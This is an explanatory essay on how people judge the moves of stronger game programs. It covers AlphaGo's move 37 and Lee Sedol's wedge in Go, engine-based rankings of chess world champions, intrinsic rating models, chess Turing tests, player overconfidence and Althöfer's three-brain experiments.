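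The objection to such a shoulder hit is that it helps the opponent take territory. The opponent usually answers by pushing along underneath, on the fourth line. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points below each stone, while a row on the fourth line encloses three, so a row of eight stones gives the opponent 24 points instead of 16. The player who made the shoulder hit gets a wall facing the centre, where territory is hard to complete and its value is hard to estimate. Teachers therefore advised against helping an opponent along the fourth line.

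Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. Regan, who was watching, recalls in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that Redmond took the move for a transmission error. Once it was clear that AlphaGo had played there, Redmond called it a very strange move. Chris Garlock, his co-commentator and an amateur 3-dan, said he had thought it was a mistake. Over the next minute or two, the commentators went from suspecting a slip, to saying they didn't understand the move, to wondering whether it might work. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* recounts that one of them double-checked his screens for an error and then said he thought they were seeing an original move.

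Lee had gone out for a cigarette when AlphaGo played the move. When he returned, he spent nearly 15 minutes of his two hours for the game deciding on a reply.

Some professionals may have been harsher. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread emeraldemon opened that day, one poster had read that a move by AlphaGo made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh, and asked if it was this one. The report is second-hand, and nobody in the thread confirmed which move it was. Another poster thought Takemiya, a Japanese 9-dan professional, would have approved of this move, because he had played similar ones even further from the edge.

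Fan Hui was now advising DeepMind and refereeing the match. He told *Wired* that he had found the move odd at first and then beautiful, and had never seen a human play it. *Wired* published his remarks after AlphaGo had won the game, and as an adviser he already had good reason to trust the program. His change of mind is therefore weaker evidence than Redmond's first reaction, which nobody had time to influence.

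One of AlphaGo's programmers then looked up the probability that its policy network had given the move. DeepMind usually describes this as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it, and Google repeated that description after the match. The network had learned from strong amateurs, so the figure is an estimate for players like them, not a count of what professionals do. A network's estimates are also least reliable for very rare moves, because it has seen so few examples. The figure does show that AlphaGo chose the move even though the part that imitated humans gave it a very low probability. Redmond, who learned of this the next day, described the move as on the edge of the program's search.

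### Praise after the win

Lee resigned after 211 moves. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, quotes Redmond calling the game beautiful and innovative. At the press conference he said that AlphaGo had played some dangerous-looking moves and made them work. Lee said he had never felt he was leading. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that move 37 was "apparently" the turning point.

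Redmond and Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan, both admired AlphaGo's play, but neither said that move 37 had won the game. Redmond still thought the next day that Lee had had a good chance until the middle game, and blamed a few slack moves that came later. Yoo put the defeat down to mistakes Lee made in overtime.

Stronger claims about the move came later, mostly from DeepMind. The company's *AlphaGo* calls the move pivotal and says it upended centuries of traditional wisdom. For a 2019 exhibition, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that the move played a decisive role, and Fan wrote that no experienced human would ever have played it. Lee has said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him that it was creative.

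### What stronger engines found

According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, which is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, would have played the same shoulder hit after making one other exchange. KataGo's main developer, a middling amateur dan player, reports that a recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. The two figures measure different things, since AlphaGo's network was predicting human moves and KataGo's has learned from self-play what strong play looks like.

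The same developer says that the evaluation hardly changes over move 37 or the few moves after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both sides had other moves that were about equally good, so move 37 wasn't the only good choice or clearly the best. The commentators were wrong to think it a mistake, but the evaluation doesn't support the claim that it won the game either.

Professionals seem to have gone wrong at least as much in evaluating move 37 as in finding it. They knew the shoulder hit as a shape but had dismissed it, and when AlphaGo played it they still had to decide whether it was good. According to KataGo's developer, the likely continuations are not complicated and lead to obvious shapes, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Looking further ahead would not have settled the question, because the line did not end in a capture or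 cut.

By contrast, top professionals quickly adopted the peep at move 15. O Meien explained why it was good for Black to play it at once. White would now answer by connecting the two stones, but might find a better answer later.

But in the forum discussion of O's book, Bill Spight checked the move with Elf, an open-source engine from Facebook. Elf rated the peep a minor error, about 5 percentage points worse than the ordinary human move. Lee made a bigger mistake by connecting, which lowered White's winning chances by about 10½ percentage points. White should have answered with a peep of its own. Uberdude, a British 4-dan, added that later versions of AlphaGo also rated the move as bad if White replied correctly.

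The professionals' first objection to the peep was therefore closer to the later verdict than their admiration. O's explanation depended on White connecting, which he took for granted. Engines disagree with each other, as Spight pointed out, and 5 points is not much. Still, a respected professional had found a convincing reason for a move that AlphaGo later stopped recommending.

### Winning by a little

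In the second half of game two, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances kept rising while the commentators changed their minds about who was ahead. Hassabis said the estimate had clearly favoured AlphaGo from about the midpoint, according to the American Go E-Journal. When Lee resigned, he was more than 10 points behind.

The confusion arose partly because professionals judge a position by counting points, while AlphaGo's value network had learned only to predict the winner. Suppose one move wins by 10 points 85% of the time and loses otherwise, and another wins by one point 95% of the time. AlphaGo would choose the second, and a commentator counting points would see a loss of nine points. Strong humans also play safe when they are ahead, but they tend to keep a margin in case they have miscounted. AlphaGo needed a smaller margin because its estimates were better and it didn't tire. So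 some late moves that looked like small mistakes may have been the surest way to win, and a close score near the end didn't mean the result was in doubt.

The fifth game had this pattern too. In *Challenge Match*, Fan (2016) gives AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning as 56% after 26 moves, over 70% after 68, 84% after 90 and 92% after 144. According to Google's log, the game was close until the very end, and the commentators went back and forth. At move 100 AlphaGo played a solid move instead of defending the centre, which Fan took as a sign that the program's estimate was very favourable. Lee played on until move 280, when he was about 2½ points behind and only half-point moves were left.

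When AlphaGo was behind, the same goal made its play look much worse to humans. Late in game four, the only one it lost, it made several strange moves that just lost points. A player who is a few points behind can play steady moves and hope to catch up through the opponent's small errors. A program that assumes good replies may rate such moves no higher than a desperate threat that fails if the opponent answers it correctly.

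### Lee's move 78

AlphaGo had the better position for the first half of game four. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly, and Lee won. Redmond called the move brilliant and said it had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li called it divine, and it became known as "God's Touch".

In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), Uberdude reported on the day of the game that two professionals commentating live, Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee, could not make the wedge work against correct replies. He was inclined to think it did work, because he doubted Gu Li would have praised it otherwise. The two commentators seem to have been right. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the wedge.

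The wedge may still have been a good practical choice. If Lee was already losing, no move could make the true result worse, and his best option was the move that gave his opponent the most chances to go wrong. But some of the professionals who called the wedge divine were judging it after it had succeeded. Kim and Hajin Lee got closer to the engine's evaluation by trying out the replies.

AlphaGo misjudged the wedge much as the club player misjudges her queen's capture when she overlooks Black's knight. Its policy network gave the move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, so the search would have explored it little, if at all, before Lee played it. The program's estimate of its chances was too high because it left out Lee's best resource. Hassabis reported that the estimate was still about 70% at move 79, when AlphaGo made its mistake, and dropped only around move 87.

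### Giving a strange move the benefit of the doubt

By the fifth game, observers had learned to be careful about calling AlphaGo's moves mistakes. Early on, AlphaGo lost a group of stones in a corner fight. Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to the one in game four, and estimated the loss at about 5 points. Hassabis also said AlphaGo had made a bad mistake, because it didn't know a standard tactical trick. Google's log, however, described a move that looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective.

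Fan later went through AlphaGo's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed when the stones died. He still called the choice foolish by human standards, but noted that the dead stones helped AlphaGo at the bottom of the board soon after. The stable estimate is only weak support for the move, because it came from the same network that had guided the choice, and the program had given a wrong estimate with high confidence two days earlier.

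In chess, giving a machine the benefit of the doubt had once led to a worse misreading. Near the end of the first game of Garry Kasparov's match against IBM's Deep Blue in New York in May 1997, the computer, in a lost position, moved a rook for no apparent reason. Kasparov won a move later. He and his helpers concluded that Deep Blue must have seen that the natural alternative lost by force, perhaps twenty or more moves ahead. No human could look that far, and the idea that a computer could was alarming.

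Deep Blue reportedly played the rook move because of a fault. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, told the statistician Nate Silver for the book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the program had been unable to select a move and had played one at random. Kasparov, then world champion, had seen depth in the move, and Silver suggests that it led him to overrate the machine. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw, and he went on to lose the match. The rook move's influence is hard to establish, because Deep Blue also played some very good moves in the second game.

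Redmond mistook move 37 for a slip because he couldn't explain it. Kasparov had made the opposite mistake, assuming that a move he couldn't explain was profound. Which assumption is safer depends on how often a program's baffling moves turn out to be good. If four out of five do, a spectator who trusts all of them will be right 80% of the time without understanding any of them. In March 2016 nobody had collected enough of AlphaGo's baffling moves to know the proportion, and by the time players knew it, they were relying on it instead of their own judgement.

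### How professional play changed

After the match, professionals tried out AlphaGo's ideas. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes one of the best known, the early 3-3 invasion. A player puts a stone on the third line from both edges, underneath an opponent's corner stone, and takes the corner territory. Textbooks had long described this as too early in the opening, because the standard sequence gave the opponent a strong outside wall. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of that sequence, so the wall was weaker and the invader could return to the corner later.

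By April 2017 Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had won a tournament game with a line that AlphaGo favoured and most players would not have considered. Another of AlphaGo's moves, the early 3-3 invasion, has since become an ordinary opening move at every level. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, said that AlphaGo had made players feel freer and that no move was impossible any more. He was describing a change in which moves players would consider, not in how well they judged them.

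Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured whether professionals' moves had improved. They took 25,033 games that 1,242 professionals played from 2015 to 2019 and had a Go program estimate how much each of 750,990 moves reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. That is exactly 30 moves per game, so the study evidently covered only part of each one. They compared moves from before and after February 2017, when the public got access to Leela, the first strong program of the new kind.

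Before then, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less, a reduction of 30%. They also made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, where an error is a move that loses 10 points or more, and their worst mistake in a game was 4 to 7 points smaller. Younger players improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues attribute this to younger players being more open to the programs and better able to use them.

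The improvement was largest early in the game, where Choi and colleagues point out that uncertainty is greatest and players have the most to learn. But openings are also the easiest part to memorise, since the same corner sequences recur often. A professional who copied the program's opening moves without understanding them would score very well by this measure.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers a much longer period, using a program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose sharply after programs surpassed humans. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before.

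Players could have memorised some of their new moves from a program. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, writing about this research, reports an estimate that about 40% of the improvement came from such moves and the other 60% from moves that differed from the program's choice. Karlsson also notes that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's 2016 games, around the time players got open-source programs they could run themselves. In AlphaGo's games they had seen only which moves a stronger player made, but with their own program they could try the move they preferred and see what was wrong with it.

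### Understanding the moves or trusting them

Fan's commentary contains some of the best evidence that professionals understood at least part of what they saw. He writes that nobody had imagined AlphaGo's jump towards the centre at move 40 of the fifth game, but everyone agreed it was right once they saw it. He explains that the jump loosely connected white groups on both sides of the board, limited Black at the top, and made it harder for Black to get out into the centre. These are ordinary ideas in Go that another professional could dispute.

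Nie Weiping, a leading Chinese professional, checked one of AlphaGo's judgements with a traditional method. In the opening of the same game, it was unclear who had gained from a local exchange. Nie imagined removing four stones of each colour that roughly cancelled out, and what remained of Black's position was plainly inefficient. He concluded that AlphaGo had been right to favour White. Professionals had used this kind of analysis long before there were strong programs, and it could have shown that AlphaGo was wrong.

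Both men knew how the game had ended, though. Fan published his analysis in September 2016 (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*) and had AlphaGo's own evaluations to work from. O Meien's account of the peep shows that professionals can explain a doubtful move just as fluently. AlphaGo made other doubtful moves. According to Uberdude, early versions tended to prefer a loose way of connecting stones in a common corner sequence, but later versions preferred the solid connection. Anyone who copied the early versions was therefore following a preference that the program later dropped.

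Weaker players were less able to judge the moves for themselves. One average amateur who had followed the Lee Sedol match said that some of the old corner sequences disappeared from games at that level. Players dropped them because they had heard the sequences were now bad, although they lacked the skill to understand why and had not been losing games because of them.

KataGo's developer doubts that a move like the shoulder hit can be explained in words, because it depends on an overall sense of which positions are preferable. Professionals today may have a better sense of this than those of 2016, but they acquired it mainly by playing, having a program correct them, and playing again. If so, a player can learn to judge such moves well without being able to give reasons. Asking her to judge a new position before she sees the program's evaluation is therefore a better test of whether she is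 relying on authority than asking for her reasons.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that accompanied particular moves, and kept those that seemed rare in human play and that another network could learn from examples. For each of these patterns, which they called concepts, they collected positions in which it affected AlphaZero's choice. Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of the positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts.

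All four grandmasters did better on the new positions, where they could not have been repeating memorised answers. They had to find the moves themselves, which takes more than recognising a good move when shown one. But four players is a very small group, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster could also have improved by learning what the program tends to play.

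## Judging players from the record of their moves

One move reveals little about the player who made it, but a chess champion's title matches contain thousands of moves. A judge who is wrong about many moves may still rank the champions correctly if the errors average out. Two computer scientists tested this with a program weaker than many of the players it judged.

### Ranking world champions with a weaker program

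Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, compared the fourteen classical world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. They took more than 37,000 positions from title matches and had the open-source program Crafty search each one twelve plies ahead. For each champion, they averaged the loss per move, in pawns, against Crafty's preferred move. A player who matches Crafty's choice on two moves and loses 0.40 and 0.08 pawns on two others averages a loss of 0.12 pawns per move. According to ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates*, the analysis starts at move 12, which leaves out much of the memorised opening play.

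José Raúl Capablanca, the third champion, had the lowest average loss, and Kramnik came next. Capablanca led partly because he preferred simple positions, in which all the champions made fewer errors. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

Many readers objected that Crafty, with a rating of about 2620, was too weak to judge world champions. The computer scientist Søren Riis made the most detailed case in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), arguing that the method measured how closely a champion's style resembled Crafty's. By this measure Crafty would get a perfect score, and much stronger engines would rank below it because they often choose different moves.

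Riis also found strong moves that Crafty had scored too low. Against Nigel Short in 2001, Garry Kasparov played a crushing bishop move that may have been the only way to win. Searching twelve plies deep, Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and didn't include it among its twenty best moves.

Over a thousand moves, a single two-pawn error by Crafty adds only 0.002 to a player's average loss. In the 2006 match between Kramnik and Veselin Topalov, Kramnik's average loss was 0.1220 and Topalov's was 0.1328, so one such error wouldn't have changed their order, but six, all against Kramnik, would have. Riis found no case in which Crafty completely misunderstood a move by Capablanca, which suggests that its errors may have affected some champions more than others.

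### When a judge's errors cancel out

Bratko and Guid replied with a simplified example. Suppose every position has one best move and *n* equally tempting inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability *p*, and the judge finds it with probability *q*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

The first term covers the positions where the player and the judge both find the best move, and the second covers those where both choose the same wrong one. With ten inferior moves and a judge who is right 70% of the time, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. Each score is lower than the player's true rate, but the scores rank the players correctly. The third player gains no advantage from being as strong as the judge.

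The formula gives the correct order for any judge who does better than random guessing, which would be right one time in eleven here. But a weaker judge needs far more moves. The table shows how many positions a judge needs from each player for the expected difference between the first two players to reach twice its standard error.

| How often the judge finds the best move | Score of the 90% player | Score of the 80% player | Positions needed from each |
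|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 100 |
| 70% | 63.3% | 56.6% | about 430 |
| 20% | 18.8% | 17.6% | about 8,300 |

All this depends on the players' mistakes being independent of the judge's. Suppose the third player, who finds the best move 70% of the time, learned chess from the judge and makes the same choice as the judge in 27% of positions, right or wrong. In the other positions, their choices are independent, as before. His score rises from 49.9% to a little over 63%, level with the best player's. Testing more positions would measure this inflated score more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

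A club player who undervalues quiet retreats has the same problem, because she will underrate every player who is good at them. Judging 37,000 positions at five minutes each would also take her about 3,100 hours.

### Repeating the ranking with other programs

Guid and Bratko next examined whether the ranking depended on Crafty. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, they repeated the analysis at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, whose scores differed clearly from the others', kept their places at every depth. They also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

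They then used three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, to analyse the play of the same three champions, with more than 20,000 positions from the other champions as a control group. At every search depth, all three programs ranked Capablanca first, the control group second, Euwe third and Steinitz last.

Repeating the full analysis with Rybka 3 gave nearly the same ranking of all fourteen champions as Crafty had. However, Crafty had placed Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every search depth, while Rybka 3 put Kasparov ahead. Bobby Fischer also did much better with Rybka 3, so a program's style seems to have some effect on the results.

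The programs agreed much more closely about the players than about individual positions. In one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten program versions searching to twelve plies gave scores from +0.20 to −0.35. Average losses also differed considerably between programs, so a figure such as 0.12 is meaningful only when compared with figures from the same program at the same depth.

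These repeats are good evidence that Capablanca's place wasn't a quirk of Crafty, but they can't rule out a bias that all the programs share. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that a quiet player is likely to have a lower average loss than one who steers the game into difficult positions to improve his winning chances. It calls Crafty's ability to rank champions counterintuitive and in need of justification. Even a perfect engine couldn't correct for that difference in style because, as Riis noted, the best drawing move in practice depends on the opponent.

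Game results provide an independent check on average loss. Peter Ballard, a reader of the 2006 article, asked how often the loser of a title match had the lower average loss. Kramnik had the lower loss in 2006 and beat Topalov, but one match is weak evidence.

Average loss is also easy to manipulate if players know they will be judged by it. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) proposes using move quality to break ties in chess, and warns that a player can lower his average by prolonging a drawn game. If his errors total four pawns over 40 moves, his average loss is 0.10 pawns per move. Playing 40 more safe moves in a dead-drawn ending reduces it to 0.05. The proposal therefore uses total loss, which safe moves don't change.

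### Turning engine scores into a rating

Guid and Bratko could rank champions, but their scores were not linked to the ordinary rating scale. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, made that link by estimating how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each available move. They collected games between players with nearly the same rating, at intervals of 100 points from 1600 to 2700. The chess engine Rybka 3, which was stronger than any of these players, scored up to 50 moves in every position.

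Their model has two parameters. Sensitivity, *s*, describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, with a smaller *s* meaning sharper perception. Competence, *c*, describes how reliably the player avoids moves that are clearly worse. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that scores δ pawns lower has probability

p = p₀^(1/g), where g = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p₀. Before using the gaps δ, Regan and Haworth shrink them when one side is ahead, because players who were half a pawn ahead had an average loss 60 to 70% higher than in level positions, and it seemed unlikely that they had become worse at chess.

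Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, with corrected gaps of 0, 0.10 and 0.60 pawns. The parameters that Regan and Haworth found for two levels of play give these probabilities.

| Rating | s | c | Best move | 0.10 worse | 0.60 worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 69% | 31% | 0.2% |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 61% | 33% | 6% |

In this position, the worst move would help a lot in telling which of the two players made it, because the weaker player chooses it about 27 times as often as the stronger player, but the best move would hardly help. Even the weaker player avoids the worst move 94% of the time, so most single moves give little evidence of who played them.

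In the real games, players rated 2700 chose Rybka's first move 56.3% of the time, and players rated 1600 chose it 42.9% of the time. Someone who knows only whether a single move matched Rybka's choice can guess which of the two groups the player came from correctly at best 57% of the time. With a thousand moves from each group, she could almost always tell which group was stronger. Players rated 2600 matched Rybka 54.2% of the time, so comparing a thousand of their moves with a thousand by players rated 2700 would rank the two groups correctly only about 83% of the time.

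The size of the errors contains more information than the number of matches. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, fit *s* and *c* to a player's moves, calculate the average loss *L* that such a player would have on a standard set of positions, and convert it to a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15413 × L

An expected loss of 0.0572 pawns corresponds to a rating of 2689. For 7,032 moves from games between players rated about 2700, the estimated rating was 2690, with a 95% interval of about 40 points either way. Regan and colleagues suggest widening such intervals by 40% because the model isn't exact, which would make this one almost 60 points either way.

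The interval narrows with the square root of the number of moves. A thousand moves at this level would give an interval of about 110 points either way, or 155 with the wider margin. Thirty moves, roughly one game, would give more than 600 points either way. For a single move, the calculation gives thousands of points, more than the whole rating scale.

Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, present the number of moves as a major advantage of the method. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games can supply 1,500 useful decisions. The resulting rating is still no more precise than one based on results, because each move contains much less information than a result. The intervals above imply a margin of about 90 points either way for 1,500 moves, before widening. Fifty results against equal opponents, with half the games drawn, would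 give a margin of about 70.

The method is most useful where results are a poor guide to skill, such as when a player wins because of an opponent's blunder or when the players being compared are from different periods. It assumes that a player's successive choices are independent, which is plainly false when a knight takes three moves to reach a planned square. It also assumes that a move never becomes less attractive to any player when its true value rises. Regan and Biswas doubt this, since weaker players may prefer weaker moves.

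The formula also cannot identify play stronger than Rybka 3's. A player who always chose Rybka's move would have no measured loss and a rating of 3571. A stronger engine that sometimes chose a different move would get a lower rating, even if its choice was right each time.

### Predicting matches between champions

The French computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot analysed many more games with a much stronger engine. CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017) reports that he had Stockfish evaluate more than two million positions from all 26,000 games played by world champions since Steinitz, which took 62,000 hours of computing. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish started from move 10 of each game, spent an average of two minutes on each move, and looked about 26 plies ahead.

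For each year of a champion's career, Alliot estimated how likely the champion was to make a mistake, and how large a mistake, when the position had a given score. A single average would not show whether a player rarely went wrong in level positions but often gave back part of a large advantage. He could then apply two players' probabilities in turn to estimate how the score would probably change over a game and calculate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

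Many of the champions played each other, so these predictions can be compared with real results. The predictions were at least as accurate as those based on ratings. This is better evidence for the method than agreement between programs, because the results of the games don't depend on an engine's evaluations.

Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, gives the predicted scores for champions in their best years. Magnus Carlsen was the favourite against all the others, with 52% against Kramnik, 54% against Fischer and 57% against Vasily Smyslov. These margins are small, since under the rating formula 57% corresponds to a rating difference of about 50 points and 52% to one of 14.

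The predicted score of 52% for Alexander Khalifman against Karpov is an advantage of 14 rating points, which is too small to show much about either player, though one reader thought it discredited the whole study. Readers also raised a more serious objection, that today's players memorise long sequences of engine moves and starting at move 10 removes only some of them. A high score for a modern champion may therefore partly measure preparation. The same problem affects the measured improvement in professional Go after 2016.

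Alliot also mentioned that a champion who is sure of winning often chooses the simplest move instead of the best one. Stockfish counts the difference between the two moves as a loss, although the player may have fully understood the position. Stockfish evaluates single moves far more reliably than Crafty did, but its evaluation doesn't show why the champion chose a move.

### Telling a human opponent from a machine

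Human observers usually judge from a game or two rather than thousands of moves. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, asked 24 players, with an average Lichess blitz rating of 1564, to decide whether they were playing a human or an engine. Each played eight games with five minutes on the clock, two against each of four opponents. The opponents were a human rated 1136, Maia (a network trained to imitate human players) set to a level of about 1100, Stockfish at a reduced level, and Stockfish at full strength. Every opponent took about ten seconds per move so that speed would not reveal the engines.

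| Opponent | Called an engine | Called a human | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 | 71% |
| Maia | 15 | 33 | 31% |
| Stockfish, reduced level | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Stockfish, full strength | 36 | 12 | 75% |

The players correctly judged whether their opponent was a human or an engine in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. Always answering "engine" would have been right 75% of the time, though the players didn't know that three of the four opponents were engines. They called Maia a human almost exactly as often as they called the real human one, so there is no sign they could tell the two apart.

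The players' success in identifying full-strength Stockfish as a machine is weak evidence that they recognised anything distinctive in its moves. They nearly always lost to it and mostly beat the human and Maia, so anyone who assumed that a very strong opponent must be a machine would have done well. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate playing style from strength, and recommend using opponents of similar ratings. Even so, the players took the strongest opponent in the experiment for a human in a quarter of its games.

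The psychologist who writes as NDpatzer concludes from this experiment that "computer moves" exist. In *Can you tell a human opponent from a machine?*, he uses the term for moves that seem impossible for a human to find but turn out to be strong. Recordings of the players thinking aloud only partly support his conclusion. The players used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often against the reduced Stockfish, which mixed strong play with deliberately inferior moves, so the strangeness of a move was a poor guide to its strength.

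Mistakes were just as ambiguous. Some players took a blunder as proof that the opponent was human, while others took it as a sign of an engine programmed to play badly.

After each game, the players also rated their opponent's strength from 1 to 7. On average they rated full-strength Stockfish highest and the reduced version second, with the human and Maia below both. That order is broadly correct, but the players had just seen how the games went. The scale also can't show how close they would have come to guessing an opponent's actual rating. Regan and Haworth's model suggests that guessing a rating from one game is hard even for a very strong judge, because the moves alone leave a margin of more than 600 points either way. A human might narrow it by noticing something the model ignores, such as an opening that only experienced players know.

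### How players misjudge their own strength

Tournament players have a precise public measure of their strength, but many don't believe it. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. According to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence*, the players reported their current rating, estimated their "true" ability, and predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches.

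On average, the players put their true ability 89 points above their rating. Under the rating formula, a player who was that much stronger would score about 63% against an opponent with the same official rating. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top-rated players were about right. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

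A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. This is a harsh test because ratings change slowly. With the usual K-factor of 20, a player who was 89 points underrated would close only about 44% of the gap in 20 games. The predictions against equally rated opponents are more convincing evidence of overconfidence. Even if some of these players were underrated, two players with the same rating can't both be right to expect a winning score against each other.

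The survey doesn't show that players are equally bad at judging others. Someone who overrates herself by 89 points can still rank two other players correctly, since her error concerns only her own rating. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, found that chess players overestimated how well they would place in a tournament but still made informed forecasts, whereas poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses with an optimistic bias. Chess players therefore seem to know a good deal about relative strength, even when they overrate themselves.

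Overconfidence could still affect how a player compares her own move with a stronger player's. If he is rated 200 points above her, her expected score against him is 0.24, but if she overrates herself by 89 points, she will estimate it at about 0.35. She might then defend her own move more often than she should. If he is 1,000 points stronger, the same error raises her estimate only from 0.003 to 0.005, which gives her almost no extra reason to prefer her own move.

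## Weaker humans choosing among stronger proposals

Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and club chess player, spent years playing games in which two chess programs each proposed a move and he chose between them. He could not play a move of his own. He called the arrangement 3-Hirn, or "three-brain", because his was the third brain in the team. Chess players normally have to both find moves and judge them, but Althöfer only had to judge.

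### The 1985 trial

Althöfer (1985), in *The "Dreihirn"*, compares the method to an architectural competition for a new stadium, in which a jury picks one of the submitted designs. He had noticed that chess computers played without a plan when their opponents were passive. He thought a human could supply the plan, while the programs would keep the team from making gross tactical errors.

Althöfer had to play a move that one of the two programs proposed, so he had no choice when they agreed. He also decided how long they computed, and gave them more time in tactical positions.

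Althöfer used two small commercial machines, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, against eight club players from his region. Each opponent played two games, and those with the best scores played two more. The team won 7 games, lost 13 and drew none. Whenever he had a choice, he picked the sharper move, which may explain the lack of draws.

In this first trial the human was the stronger partner. The two machines were rated about 1500 on a Swedish list of chess computers, while Althöfer's tournament rating was between 1900 and 2000. The team's 35% score corresponds to a rating about 108 points below its opponents'. One opponent was rated about 1850. If that was typical, the team played at about 1740, which is 240 points above its machines, but the gain was only about 90 points if the opponents averaged 1700. Twenty games are too few for a precise estimate, and two standard errors either way give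 a range from about 320 points below the opponents to 45 above.

### One game, choice by choice

Althöfer published both programs' proposals for the team's last game, against Axel Boldt. The programs disagreed on 21 of the 33 moves, and Althöfer chose Mephisto II's move 13 times and Mephisto III's 8 times. The team, playing White, came out of the opening two pawns ahead with a winning position. Three moves decided the game.

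| Move | Mephisto II proposed | Mephisto III proposed | Althöfer chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Queen takes a pawn | Knight gives check | Queen takes the pawn |
| 28 | Knight to the c-file | Queen retreats | Knight to the c-file |
| 29 | Knight takes the black queen | Bishop to the c-file | Bishop to the c-file |

At move 25, White could have won directly by moving a rook to the centre. Neither program proposed it, so even a perfect judge could not have chosen it.

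At move 28, Althöfer chose between a knight move and a queen retreat, and wrongly picked the knight move. Black captured the knight with his queen. If White took the queen, Black's rook and bishop would force mate, starting with a capture next to White's king. Althöfer wrote that he had completely missed this. The queen retreat would have left the position unclear, but to see that it was better, he needed to find Black's queen sacrifice.

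The sacrifice was beyond the programs' look-ahead too. On the next move Mephisto II proposed taking the queen. Althöfer chose the other program's move, which avoided the immediate mate, but Black still won.

### Stronger programs, same human

Althöfer replaced the programs as better ones came out. By the end of 1996 he had played about 130 such games under tournament conditions. His best program by then was rated above 2400, and his own rating had never exceeded 2000. A player rated 1950 would expect to score about 7% against an opponent rated 2400, so in these later games a weaker human was choosing among stronger proposals.

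In November 1994 Althöfer entered a seven-round tournament with three human players, rated between 1800 and 2200, and eight programs. He used Mephisto Lyon and The King. In the third round the team got into a very bad position against the program Schach 3.0. Althöfer thought most chess computers would have lost it, but he found counterplay that began with two modest pawn moves, at moves 30 and 35. He said any average program could have won after Black retreated a knight to the wrong square at move 42.

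He had hoped a human would contribute this kind of plan, one that runs through a dozen moves. But he picked this one game afterwards, and the published score doesn't show which program proposed which move. A program playing alone might have made the same pawn moves.

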